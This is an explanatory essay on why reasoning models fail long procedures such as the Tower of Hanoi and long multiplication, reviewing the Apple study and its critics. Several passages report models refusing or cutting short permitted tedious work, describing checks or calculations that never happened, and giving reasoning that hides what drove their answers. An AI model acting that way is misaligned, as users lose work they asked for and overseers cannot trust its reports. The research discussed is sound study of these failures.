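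Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If a model makes the same mistake more than half the time in some position, voting will select that mistake. That may be why voting helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B vote on the total after every two words, without written steps. Models in that condition usually got the total wrong, so the correct total rarely had a majority.

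Completing the million-move puzzle is strong evidence that the model can do the individual steps. If it couldn't reliably make a legal and correct move from a given position, it would have failed long before the end, however many votes the program took. The puzzle's length is therefore no obstacle as long as something other than the model catches its errors and keeps track of the position.

The result doesn't show that the model could keep its place over thousands of moves in its own text, where the position depends on everything it has written so far. It also provides no evidence about drive. The program requested one move at a time and always continued to the next, so the model never had a long task to abandon.

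## Models that stop short on longer problems

A model that has to write out a whole solution, without a program like MAKER's to request each move, can stop early or replace most of the moves with a guess. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models wrote out less reasoning once a puzzle became too hard for them, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Some readers took this as proof that the models can't carry out long procedures, while others replied that the models hadn't tried.

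The best-known puzzle in the study was the Tower of Hanoi. To move three discs from the first peg to the third, we move the top two to the middle peg in three moves, move the largest disc to the third peg, and then put the other two on top of it in three more moves, for a total of seven. The same method works for any tower. If a tower takes *M* moves, a tower with one more disc takes *M* moves to uncover the largest disc, one to move it and *M* to rebuild the rest on top, or 2*M* + 1. A single disc takes one move, so the totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, which gives the formula 2ᵈ − 1 for *d* discs.

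Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to find. In the shortest solution, every other move takes the smallest disc to the next peg, going round in the same direction. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disc. With 10 discs, this routine takes 1,023 moves.

### Less thinking on harder puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. A program checked every move. It accepted any Tower of Hanoi solution that reached the goal using only legal moves, even if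 a shorter one existed.

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and o3-mini at two settings. For comparison, the researchers tested Claude with thinking off and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers. They took 25 replies from each model at each size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero for both kinds of model. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with 5 discs. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, puts its accuracy at under 80% with 7 discs and close to zero with 8. R1 solved 18.2% of the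 8-disc puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at 9 discs.

As the puzzles got larger, the models at first did more thinking, meaning the text they write before the final answer. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they began to think less, although most replies were far below the length limit. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models' thinking has a "fundamental scaling limitation".

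### The same curve in multiplication

Dalton (2025), in *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*, looked for the same pattern by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to multiply two *n*-digit numbers, with thinking budgets from none to about 16,000 tokens. At every budget, accuracy dropped abruptly as the numbers got longer, and a larger budget moved the drop to longer numbers. Token use rose with *n* and then fell steeply. This rise and fall was clearest with a budget of 4,096 tokens, of which the model used at most about 3,000, and least regular with the largest budget.

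Multiplication is a useful check because its answer is short. The product of two 13-digit numbers has at most 26 digits, so nearly all the tokens go into the working. At ten to twenty tokens per step, 3,000 tokens would be enough for the full school method on numbers of roughly 7 to 10 digits. Each extra digit adds steps, so a model that kept to the procedure in the same format would write more as the numbers grew. Claude wrote less, so it had probably stopped following the full procedure.

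Dalton also found that raising the budget from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy, although the model still used fewer than 4,096. If that is right, the model already had enough room under the smaller budget, and the larger one changed how it worked. But an average below the limit, such as 3,000 tokens, could combine many short replies with some that hit the limit, and a higher limit would help those.

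Dalton gives no sample sizes, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. Dalton concludes that reasoning models can't apply an algorithm to inputs of arbitrary length and probably rely on rules of thumb that fail on long ones. Falling token use fits that explanation, but it measures only how much working the model wrote, not whether a full calculation would have been correct.

### Room for the answer

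Some critics gave a simpler explanation for the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi: the solutions were too long to write out. In the study, each move is a triple such as [1, 0, 2], meaning that disc 1 goes from peg 0 to peg 2. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) estimate about 8 tokens per move in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, and Lawsen (2025) estimates 10 in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

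| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list, at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

The original study used towers of up to 20 discs. With 13 or more discs, the list of moves doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens by either estimate, so these failures were certain in advance and show nothing about the models. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all towers of more than 12 discs.

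Even 12 discs may be too many, because the prompt requires the model to write out the complete list of moves whenever it explores a solution in its thinking, and again in its answer. Following these instructions would take about 82,000 tokens.

But the collapse came at 8 or 9 discs, where the list of moves takes no more than about 5,000 tokens and even two copies fit easily within the limit. Khan and colleagues are wrong to match the reported failures to the 13-disc ceiling, because the models failed well before reaching it. The length limit explains only the failures on the largest towers.

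### Crossings that nobody could make

River Crossing had a worse problem, because the original study included puzzles that can't be solved and counted every reply to them as a failure. With a boat that holds three people, there is no solution for six or more pairs. The revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their main finding still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs on. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings.

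Lawsen's comment, written mostly by Claude Opus, made these objections famous. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying it was intended as "obvious satire", and The Decoder reports that Lawsen described it as a joke filled with errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still circulating it as a real refutation.

In the first version, Lawsen wrongly assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step of its reasoning. This error matters for the argument about length because it put the largest possible tower at 6 or 7 discs, close to the observed collapse. In the revised version, Lawsen drops the assumption and concedes that most models failed well before they reached their output limit. The objection about River Crossing doesn't depend on Lawsen's reliability, since it follows from an older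 mathematical result and Apple's researchers changed their test.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials to support firm conclusions. Writing the program shows that a model can state the algorithm, which nobody in the dispute doubts. The model may also be reproducing a program from its training text, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. In either case, the result doesn't show whether the model can make 255 moves in a row without a mistake.

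### The argument for missing ability

Shojaee and colleagues have three further reasons to think that the models couldn't do the work. The first is that the models collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included pseudocode for the recursive method, so that they didn't have to find a solution themselves. Following a method should be much easier than devising one, so the researchers infer that the models are bad at executing steps. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors, told Marcus that "all it has to do is follow the steps".

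This result makes it unlikely that the models failed because they lacked the algorithm. But as Goedecke (2025) points out in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, the algorithm appears so often in training text that the models almost certainly knew it already. The pseudocode therefore gave them little new information, and it gave them no new reason to do the work. The prompt allows the model to use the pseudocode as a scratchpad but doesn't instruct it to write out every step. A model that avoids writing 1,023 moves would presumably avoid them with the pseudocode too.

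Goedecke adds that one of the reasoning models managed one more disc with the algorithm. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so the gain is larger than it sounds.

To address the point about familiarity, the revised paper includes a second experiment, on Checker Jumping, which models have probably seen less often. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. However, that algorithm is a search that tries every possible move and backs up at dead ends, so following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution itself. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether a model can follow a short list of instructions.

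The second reason is that mistakes came early and in odd places. With 10 discs, Claude's first error came after more than 100 correct moves, but with 12 discs it came before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues argue that a model applying one consistent procedure wouldn't fail sooner on the larger tower. This argument holds only if the model worked through the moves in both cases. If it wrote the 12-disc list without doing so, an early error only shows that it guessed badly.

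The third reason is River Crossing, which is the hardest to explain by lack of drive. Claude almost always got the 31 moves of a 5-disc Tower of Hanoi right, but in River Crossing with three pairs it typically made an illegal crossing by the fourth of 11, and 11 crossings are too few to be tedious. Goedecke accepts that the puzzles with short solutions are the best counterargument to the claim that models fail because they lack the drive for long work.

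In one such failure from the paper, with only two pairs, Claude repeatedly rejected safe crossings because it saw violations that weren't there. It then overlooked a real violation in its third crossing, called the plan perfect and gave it as the answer. Claude was clearly trying, but River Crossing with a small boat has no simple routine like the one for the Tower of Hanoi, so the solver has to search for a safe order. The failure is good evidence that Claude was bad at planning under constraints, and weaker evidence about its ability to follow procedures in which every step is already settled.

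Marcus defends Apple's interpretation. He notes that Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that beginning students still write programs for it. He concedes that many people also fail with 8 discs, but says that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a model with gigabytes of it. He responded to further objections in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

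The comparison with a computer program shows that the models were unreliable at the task, but not why. The point about memory is partly right, because a model can keep track of the discs by writing down their positions. But this works only if the model does write them down, so the argument still depends on how much working the model chose to produce.

### The argument for missing drive

Goedecke tried some of the Apple prompts on R1 and read its thinking. With 10 discs, R1 recalled the standard solution, calculated that it takes 1,023 moves, and wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". It then searched for a shortcut and failed to find one. With fewer discs, it wrote that the work would be tedious, even when told to go through the whole sequence, but then did it.

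On this account, a model first estimates how many moves a problem will take. It makes them one by one if there are only a few, but looks for a shortcut if there are hundreds or thousands. A small tower therefore tests whether the model can carry out the moves, while a large one tests whether it can invent a shortcut that may not exist. This would explain why models think less on larger towers, since a search for a shortcut can be much shorter than working through a thousand moves.

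Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, reran the Tower of Hanoi test and saw something similar in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 9 or more discs, Claude wrote that making the moves by hand would take too many tokens. It gave the correct algorithm, then a wrong list of moves in the required format, without reasoning about them. In Anthropic's chat app, Claude Opus 4 regularly declined the 10-disc puzzle outright, calling it "extremely tedious and error prone". Lawsen's comment cites a reply, captured by a Twitter user, in which a model wrote part of a solution followed by "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

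These replies include a refusal, a shortcut and a solution that stops early, all of which count as giving up when there is room to finish. R1's remark that the task is "impossible" is harder to classify. It could have meant only that the work would be tiresome, which would be a failure of drive, or it could have reflected a false belief, because the 10-disc list takes only about 10,000 tokens.

Kevin Bryan, quoted by thezvi in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, attributes these failures to training. He says that if he had five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper, he would give an approximation or a rule of thumb, and that reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to do the same. The length penalties described earlier make this plausible, but the quotation offers no evidence that such a penalty caused these particular failures.

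### What shrinking effort can prove

If Goedecke is right that R1 hardly ever attempts a 10-disc tower, its score of zero doesn't measure *r*, the share of real attempts that succeed. The unused budget therefore undermines the claim that the collapse proves missing ability, but it doesn't show that R1 would have succeeded if it had tried. Goedecke grants that we don't know whether the model "could buckle down and complete the thousand-move sequence".

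Less thinking doesn't always mean fewer steps, either. On the Tower of Hanoi, the final answer is a complete list of moves, and Lawsen's revised comment notes that on large towers models tend to go straight to this list. A model that made every move in its answer and none in its thinking would seem, in Apple's graphs, to have reduced its effort. The length of the list would help show whether it gave up. Ten disks require at least 1,023 moves, so a wrong list of that length suggests the model attempted the whole task, whereas a list of 60 shows that it stopped early. Dalton's multiplication test avoids this problem because the answer is a single number, which can't include the intermediate steps.

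The study may also undercount how often models give up. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only replies that followed the requested format. An outright refusal like Opus 4's contains no list of moves, so their filter would presumably have removed it.

However, Chan's and Goedecke's examples of missing drive come from puzzles slightly larger than those at which the models' accuracy collapsed. Chan saw Claude skip the reasoning from 9 discs on, but Claude's accuracy had already collapsed at 8, so the skipping doesn't explain that collapse. Goedecke's main example comes from R1 at 10 discs, but R1 had already collapsed at 9. Both models may have first become unable to solve the puzzle and then, at a slightly larger size, stopped trying.

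### What one extra disc changes

The puzzle's structure provides another way to check whether occasional slips can explain the collapse. An 8-disc solution consists of a 7-disc solution, one move of the largest disc, and another 7-disc solution. If a model slips at a constant rate, its success rate with 8 discs should therefore be roughly the square of its rate with 7. Claude solved somewhat under 80% of the 7-disc puzzles, so it should have solved about 60% of the 8-disc ones, but it solved almost none. Even if its true rate with 7 discs were only 60%, it should have solved 36% with 8.

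Accumulated slips could explain R1's final collapse, though Claude's was too steep for that. R1's success rate of 18.2% with 8 discs implies about 3% with 9, and at that rate 25 attempts would often produce no correct answers.

The position of the errors supports this conclusion about Claude. With 8 discs, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. That is within the first 127 moves, which are a 7-disc solution with two of the pegs swapped. Claude usually completed a 7-disc solution when that was the whole puzzle, so adding the eighth disc must have made Claude less accurate as well as lengthening the task.

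Claude may have worked less carefully once it saw how long the solution would be, which would be a failure of drive. Or it may have lost track more easily with another disc to follow, or memorised solutions for small towers but not for 8 discs. Either of these would be a limit of ability, and the scores don't distinguish them from a failure of drive.

The same reasoning applies to the strange result with 10 and 12 discs. The shortest 12-disc solution begins with the entire 10-disc solution. If Claude was following it, an error before move 50 with 12 discs came on a move that it had typically got right with 10. Harder moves can't explain that, unless the two extra discs at the bottom of the first peg confused it. If it wrote both lists without working, as Chan saw, where it went wrong might be fairly arbitrary.

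The gap could also be due to chance. If Claude slipped about once in 75 moves at both sizes, and the published figures are averages over 25 replies, a gap of 50 moves would arise about one time in fifty. Those odds are low, but Shojaee and colleagues picked this pair out of many sizes, which makes a chance gap more plausible. The first error also came earlier with 8 discs than with 10, which neither reduced effort on larger towers nor a constant slip rate predicts.

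Choosing each token at random gives a model many opportunities to go wrong in a long list. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues test whether this causes the collapse by having R1 always choose the most probable token. R1 then failed with 8 discs, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with random choice. They conclude that random choice isn't the main cause of the collapse.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Without random choice, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so 25 replies to one puzzle amount to about one attempt. A model with an 18% success rate would probably fail a single attempt. Even if random choice doesn't cause the failures, the model could still make slips, because the most probable token can be wrong.

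### Asking for a few moves at a time

If models fail because the whole solution is too long or too tedious, they should do better when they only have to write part of it at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 3 to 10 discs, running each size ten times. They asked for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about 8 discs.

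This is evidence against output length as the cause, and weaker evidence against lack of drive, because no request asked for the whole list of moves. But each request still showed how large the tower was, and Gemini used fewer tokens per request once the tower became too large for it to solve. Each request also started from a position in the middle of the puzzle, so Gemini had to work out how far it had got instead of continuing its own list. One wrong move made the whole attempt fail. MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 discs by voting on every move, which this experiment didn't do.

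In another version, two copies of Gemini took turns and shared a record of the moves. They began to struggle with only 4 discs. In most attempts they made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Their token use stayed high on the larger towers, so a lack of drive is a poor explanation. But Gemini did better without a partner, so the failure may be due more to the turn-taking setup than to the model.

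The results on River Crossing changed far more. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. With 100 pairs, the puzzle takes nearly 200 crossings, but the routine is simple. One pair stays with the boat and brings the others over one pair at a time. So repetitive work of this length didn't in itself make Gemini stop early or make mistakes. An 8-disc tower takes only slightly more moves, 255, but each one depends on a position that keeps changing.

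The hardest versions were much smaller, with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini used the most tokens on these and had its lowest success rates. High effort with poor results is the reverse of the Apple pattern, and it suggests that Gemini lacked the ability to find a safe order. Khan and colleagues saw another model, o4-mini, fail on five pairs without tools. After long and faulty reasoning, it declared in some runs that the puzzle was "logically impossible", although a solution exists. Unlike R1 with its 1,023 moves, o4-mini had made a real attempt.

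Reported successes are harder to interpret. Two readers who commented on Marcus's article said chatbots had solved towers of 8 and 9 discs for them. One reply included code and the other an animation, so the models may have run a program instead of making the moves themselves.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the problem size at which a model's accuracy collapses can change quickly. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 handled lists slightly longer than the 2,047 moves of an 11-disc tower. Adding numbers from a list differs from tracking discs, but GPT-5 attempted a procedure of that length and usually completed it correctly.

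## Giving up because failure is expected

A model that expects to make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves has a reason not to start. Lawrence Chan, who reran the Tower of Hanoi test, took this view of the models that wouldn't make the moves by hand. He argued that looking for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps is, if anything, a sign of good judgement. He said he would write a script himself, because he almost certainly couldn't write out all the moves without a mistake. If he is right, missing ability causes missing drive, so the two aren't rival explanations.

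Cognitive scientists have a theory of when it makes sense to stop thinking. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) traces it to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that people settle for a good enough option because their time and memory are limited. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea into resource rationality, which treats thinking as a series of small operations that each take time and effort. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that the best strategy has the highest expected reward after a deduction for the time and effort it is expected to take. Someone who rounds a restaurant bill to work out the tip gets a slightly wrong figure, but the exact one isn't worth the effort. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) explains many human errors this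 way, as the result of shortcuts that people need because their resources are limited.

### One refusal, two cures

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each step subtracts *c* points either way. A model with per-step accuracy *p* completes *n* steps correctly with probability *pⁿ*, so an attempt is worth making when *pⁿ* is greater than *nc*.

| Per-step accuracy | Cost per step | Steps | Chance of success | Total cost | Worth trying? |
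|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.0005 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 0.0005 | 1,023 | 0.36 | 0.51 | No |
| 99.99% | 0.0005 | 1,023 | 0.90 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 99.9% | 0.0002 | 1,023 | 0.36 | 0.20 | Yes |

At 99.9% accuracy and a penalty of 0.0005 per step, the model would work through 400 steps, about as many as a 12-digit multiplication takes, but would refuse a 10-disc tower. Either greater accuracy or a smaller penalty would get it to attempt the tower, and someone who sees only the refusal can't tell which change the model needs. The more accurate model would solve 90% of the towers, while the model with the smaller penalty would solve only 36%.

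These numbers are invented to show the logic, which doesn't require a language model to calculate *pⁿ* or estimate the effort a step takes. If long attempts usually failed and earned no reward during training, a model could learn much the same behaviour without predicting failure.

The calculation does show that the two factors in the earlier formula, *a* × *r*, needn't be independent. A lower chance of success can also reduce the share of problems that the model attempts, which turns a gradual decline into a sudden drop. With 9 discs, or 511 moves, the 99.9% model tries because its 60% chance of success exceeds the 0.26 assigned to the effort. With 10 discs it doesn't try, so its score falls to zero, whereas a model that always tried would score 36%.

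Claude's performance collapses this way between 7 and 8 discs, and a penalty of between about 0.0024 and 0.006 per move would reproduce the collapse. This only weakly supports the explanation, because a suitable penalty can place the collapse at almost any number of discs. In Chan's rerun, Claude also didn't start skipping the work until 9 discs.

Expected failure is a worse explanation for stopping partway. Suppose the 99.9% model starts the 10-disc tower and gets 600 moves right. The remaining 423 have a 65% chance of success and carry a penalty of only 0.21, so it should continue. Under the general rule in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model should stop as soon as the expected reward for continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. A model following this rule would quit midway only if something changed, for example if it detected a mistake or the steps proved harder than expected.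 When a model makes several dozen correct moves and then writes that the pattern continues, the cause looks more like a habit of keeping answers short.

A penalty for wrong answers can discourage an attempt even if effort isn't penalised. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to abstain, analyses a training scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As with the earlier penalty for overlong answers, an attempt has a positive expected score only if its chance of success is above one half. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that means fewer than about 693 steps. A model trained this way would again have reason to attempt 9 discs and refuse 10, but making each step take less effort wouldn't change its decision.

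### Choosing a cheaper method

Hu and colleagues looked for a trade-off between effort and reward in DeepSeek-R1, a Qwen3 reasoning model and their non-reasoning counterparts. Each of their 3,000 puzzles resembles a panel of switches, only two of which control a lamp. The model sees a list of trials, each recording which switches were on and whether the lamp lit, and has to identify the two switches. It can test every pair against all the trials, or go through the trials one by one and eliminate the pairs that each rules out.

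With few switches, the models mostly tested every pair. As the number of switches rose towards 16, which makes 120 pairs, they increasingly crossed pairs out instead. They did this less when the lamp lit only if exactly one of the two switches was on, a rule under which each trial tends to eliminate fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without an explicit reward for saving computation.

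The models could have changed method because they had learned which method suits which kind of puzzle. Changing method also isn't giving up. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, and R1 stayed close to perfect, so the puzzles never got large enough for refusing to be the sensible choice.

### Do models expect to fail?

Chan's explanation requires models to predict that they will fail at the tasks they decline. Most of the evidence on their predictions, which comes largely from programming, shows that they predict success far too often.

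In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them attempt the problems separately. Every model overestimated its success rate. The researchers switched reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the problem in its hidden working before giving an estimate.

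Larger tasks gave similar results. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software repairs that typically involve several files. Before any attempt, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded on 22%. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reported the same bias on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a strong openly available model, overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41 points, and estimated an 88% chance of success on one task that it failed in all 32 attempts.

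A model could be too optimistic overall and still know which tasks are riskier. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested did better than chance at this. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, when a task Claude Opus 4.5 solved was paired with one it failed, its advance estimate was higher for the solved task about 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference is within the margin of error. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) also found that models are generally poor at predicting features of their own answers, including which questions they will find difficult, and that larger models aren't consistently better.

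Overconfidence should make models give up too rarely. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move that believed it had 99.99% would expect to solve the 10-disc tower 90% of the time, but would solve it only 36% of the time. So these results count against expected failure as a general explanation for low drive. They don't rule it out for long mechanical tasks, where the number of steps is obvious in advance. R1, for example, was not overconfident when it called 1,023 moves impossible.

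Barkan and colleagues also tested whether expectations affect what models attempt. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. They chose the tasks so that a model would fail half of them on average. The models accepted most contracts for which they estimated a chance of success above some level, and declined most of the rest. Their decisions were therefore roughly rational given their estimates, but those estimates were too high.

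Failing made some models more cautious. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, although its stated chance of success had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. This is good evidence that past failures can reduce a model's willingness to try, at least when failure is penalized.

The model's estimate may not have determined its decision. The model had to write both on a single line, with the estimate immediately before the decision, and the prompt told it to decline any contract on which it wasn't confident. After writing 30%, it would probably write "no" even if something else would have determined its choice without this setup. An ordinary request to multiply two numbers doesn't ask for an estimate, penalize mistakes or mention that the model may decline.

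Studies disagree about how confidence changes during a task. When Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 read unfinished repairs, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below the true success rate of 27%. The estimate fell by similar amounts whether the repair eventually succeeded or failed. In a third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the model doing the repair gave the estimates itself, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The results may differ because a model reading unfinished work doubts it more than the model producing it does, though the tasks also differed. If a model gave up because of doubts like the reader's, it would abandon attempts that would have succeeded about as often as those that would have failed.

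### Using a calculator when it is needed

Arithmetic with a calculator is a closer test, because a model that expects to make mistakes can easily use the calculator instead. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it got that problem wrong at least once in ten tries without one. They then made the calculator available and recorded whether the model used it.

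On 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems, the models either didn't use a calculator when they needed one or used one when they didn't. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator on only about a quarter of the problems where it needed one. Qwen3-8B used it on about three quarters of such problems, but also on nearly half of the problems it always got right without one.

A simple classifier could often predict from a model's internal values whether the model needed help. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the mismatch arises between recognising the need and acting on it. That conclusion assumes that the model recognises whatever a classifier can read from its internal values, but the information might be present without affecting behaviour. In the late layers, just before the model began its reply, the pattern that signalled need was almost unrelated to the pattern that signalled a calculator call.

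Other studies also find early signs of whether a model will succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success from a model's internal values before it writes anything, although simple classifiers became less accurate when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds the signal within the first few tokens of reasoning. So a network may well contain the information it would need to give up when failure is likely. That makes Chan's explanation possible, but the calculator results suggest that models often don't act on such information.

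In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiplication, including squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. They first asked each model whether it needed help, without mentioning a calculator, then separately observed whether it used one. On the shorter products, GPT-5.5 often used the calculator after reporting that it didn't need help. Llama-3.2-3B used it on all 1,000 long squares but got every one wrong.

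Wu and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens. At the earlier guess of ten tokens per step, that is enough for the school method on numbers of about four digits. A model without a calculator would therefore fail most of the long squares even if every step was correct. But using a calculator isn't a sure sign that a model expected to fail without one, since it is also much less work.

### Trusting a quick answer too much

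A model can also skip the work because it expects a shortcut to succeed. In the invented example, doing all 400 steps has a net value of 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47 for the 99.9% model. If it put the chance that a quick, nearly effortless estimate is exactly right at 50%, it would choose the estimate. The true chance of guessing a 24-digit product is practically zero, so the model would have abandoned a calculation it could probably have completed.

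This explanation fits the evidence of overconfidence better than the idea that the model expects to fail. The forum commenter also suggested that o3-mini was overconfident in its estimate. If so, correcting that belief might be enough to get the full calculation, without improving the model's accuracy or reducing the work each step takes.

Models often judge finished work poorly. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B assess its own 32 attempts at one command-line task. It rated 31 as successful, but only one was. Kaddour and colleagues found that a model's estimates were less overconfident when they asked it to look for bugs in a repair instead of asking whether the repair was correct.

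A reply may even describe a check or a calculation that never happened. The "reliable computational tool" that Anand found in DeepSeek V3's reply is one example. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined another in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down. It wrote a value for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation in the trace, though they note that their method could have missed one. When the prompt suggested that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards and chose a cosine that would give 4.

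Such a reply looks like an attempt, so it can hide a lack of drive. It can also hide a lack of ability, which seems the better explanation here because Haiku had no practical way to work out that cosine in its head. The invented tool is harder to classify. DeepSeek V3 could have checked the product by multiplying again in writing, but claiming to have checked it takes far fewer tokens.

### Whether the stated reason is the cause

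Much of the argument that models give up because they expect to fail relies on what they write when they stop. Claude Opus 4's phrase "extremely tedious and error prone" covers both parts of the calculation above, the effort of the steps and the risk of a mistake. Lawsen's revised *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that models may stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. But people also write that a list is too long to give in full, so a model could have learned both the phrase and the habit of stopping there from human text. In that case, the phrase would not explain why the model stops.

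Models do give false accounts of their own arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Written reasoning produced before an answer can be just as misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) considers a possible explanation, that the model settles on the hinted answer before it writes anything and then produces a justification for it.

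A refusal could come about in the same way. The model might already favour a short reply once it has read the request for 1,023 moves, and then cite tedium or errors as a plausible justification. The hint experiments show that a sensible stated reason can leave out what actually changed a model's answer. They don't show that refusals happen this way, since they concern which answer a model gives and not how much work it does.

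On smaller towers, Goedecke saw R1 write that the work would be tedious and then do it anyway, so such a remark can't be enough to make it stop. It may still contribute to a refusal, because a list of 1,023 moves is unlikely to follow a sentence that calls those moves impossible. This could happen even if the sentence began as a stock phrase and never reflected any estimate of the model's chances of success.

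## Tests that could tell the two apart

A model's stated reason for stopping is weak evidence, so a better test is to change the prompt, the settings or the model itself and measure the effect. A higher score is still hard to interpret, because most changes could raise either factor in the earlier formula *a* × *r*, where *a* is the share of problems the model really attempts and *r* is the share of those attempts that succeed.

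Suppose a model is asked for 100 products of 13-digit numbers and has plenty of room to work them all out. It works out 40 in full, gets 20 of those right and guesses the other 60. After a change to the prompt, it gets 40 right. It may have worked out 80 in full with the same accuracy as before, in which case it had lacked drive. Or it may have worked out the same 40 without mistakes, in which case the change made its calculations more accurate. A good test therefore counts full attempts as well as right answers. That requires access to the model's reasoning, which some companies hide.

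### Telling the model to persist

The easiest test is to tell the model to carry out every step. If it lacks only drive, it should write out the whole procedure, and its full attempts should succeed about as often as full attempts did without the instruction. If it lacks ability, it may still write out more of the steps, but it will keep making mistakes.

If a model repeatedly succeeds without tools after such an instruction, it had the ability under those conditions, but this doesn't show why it failed before. In the forum exchange, the instruction before o3-mini's one success both named the method and dismissed the time it would take, so either part could have helped.

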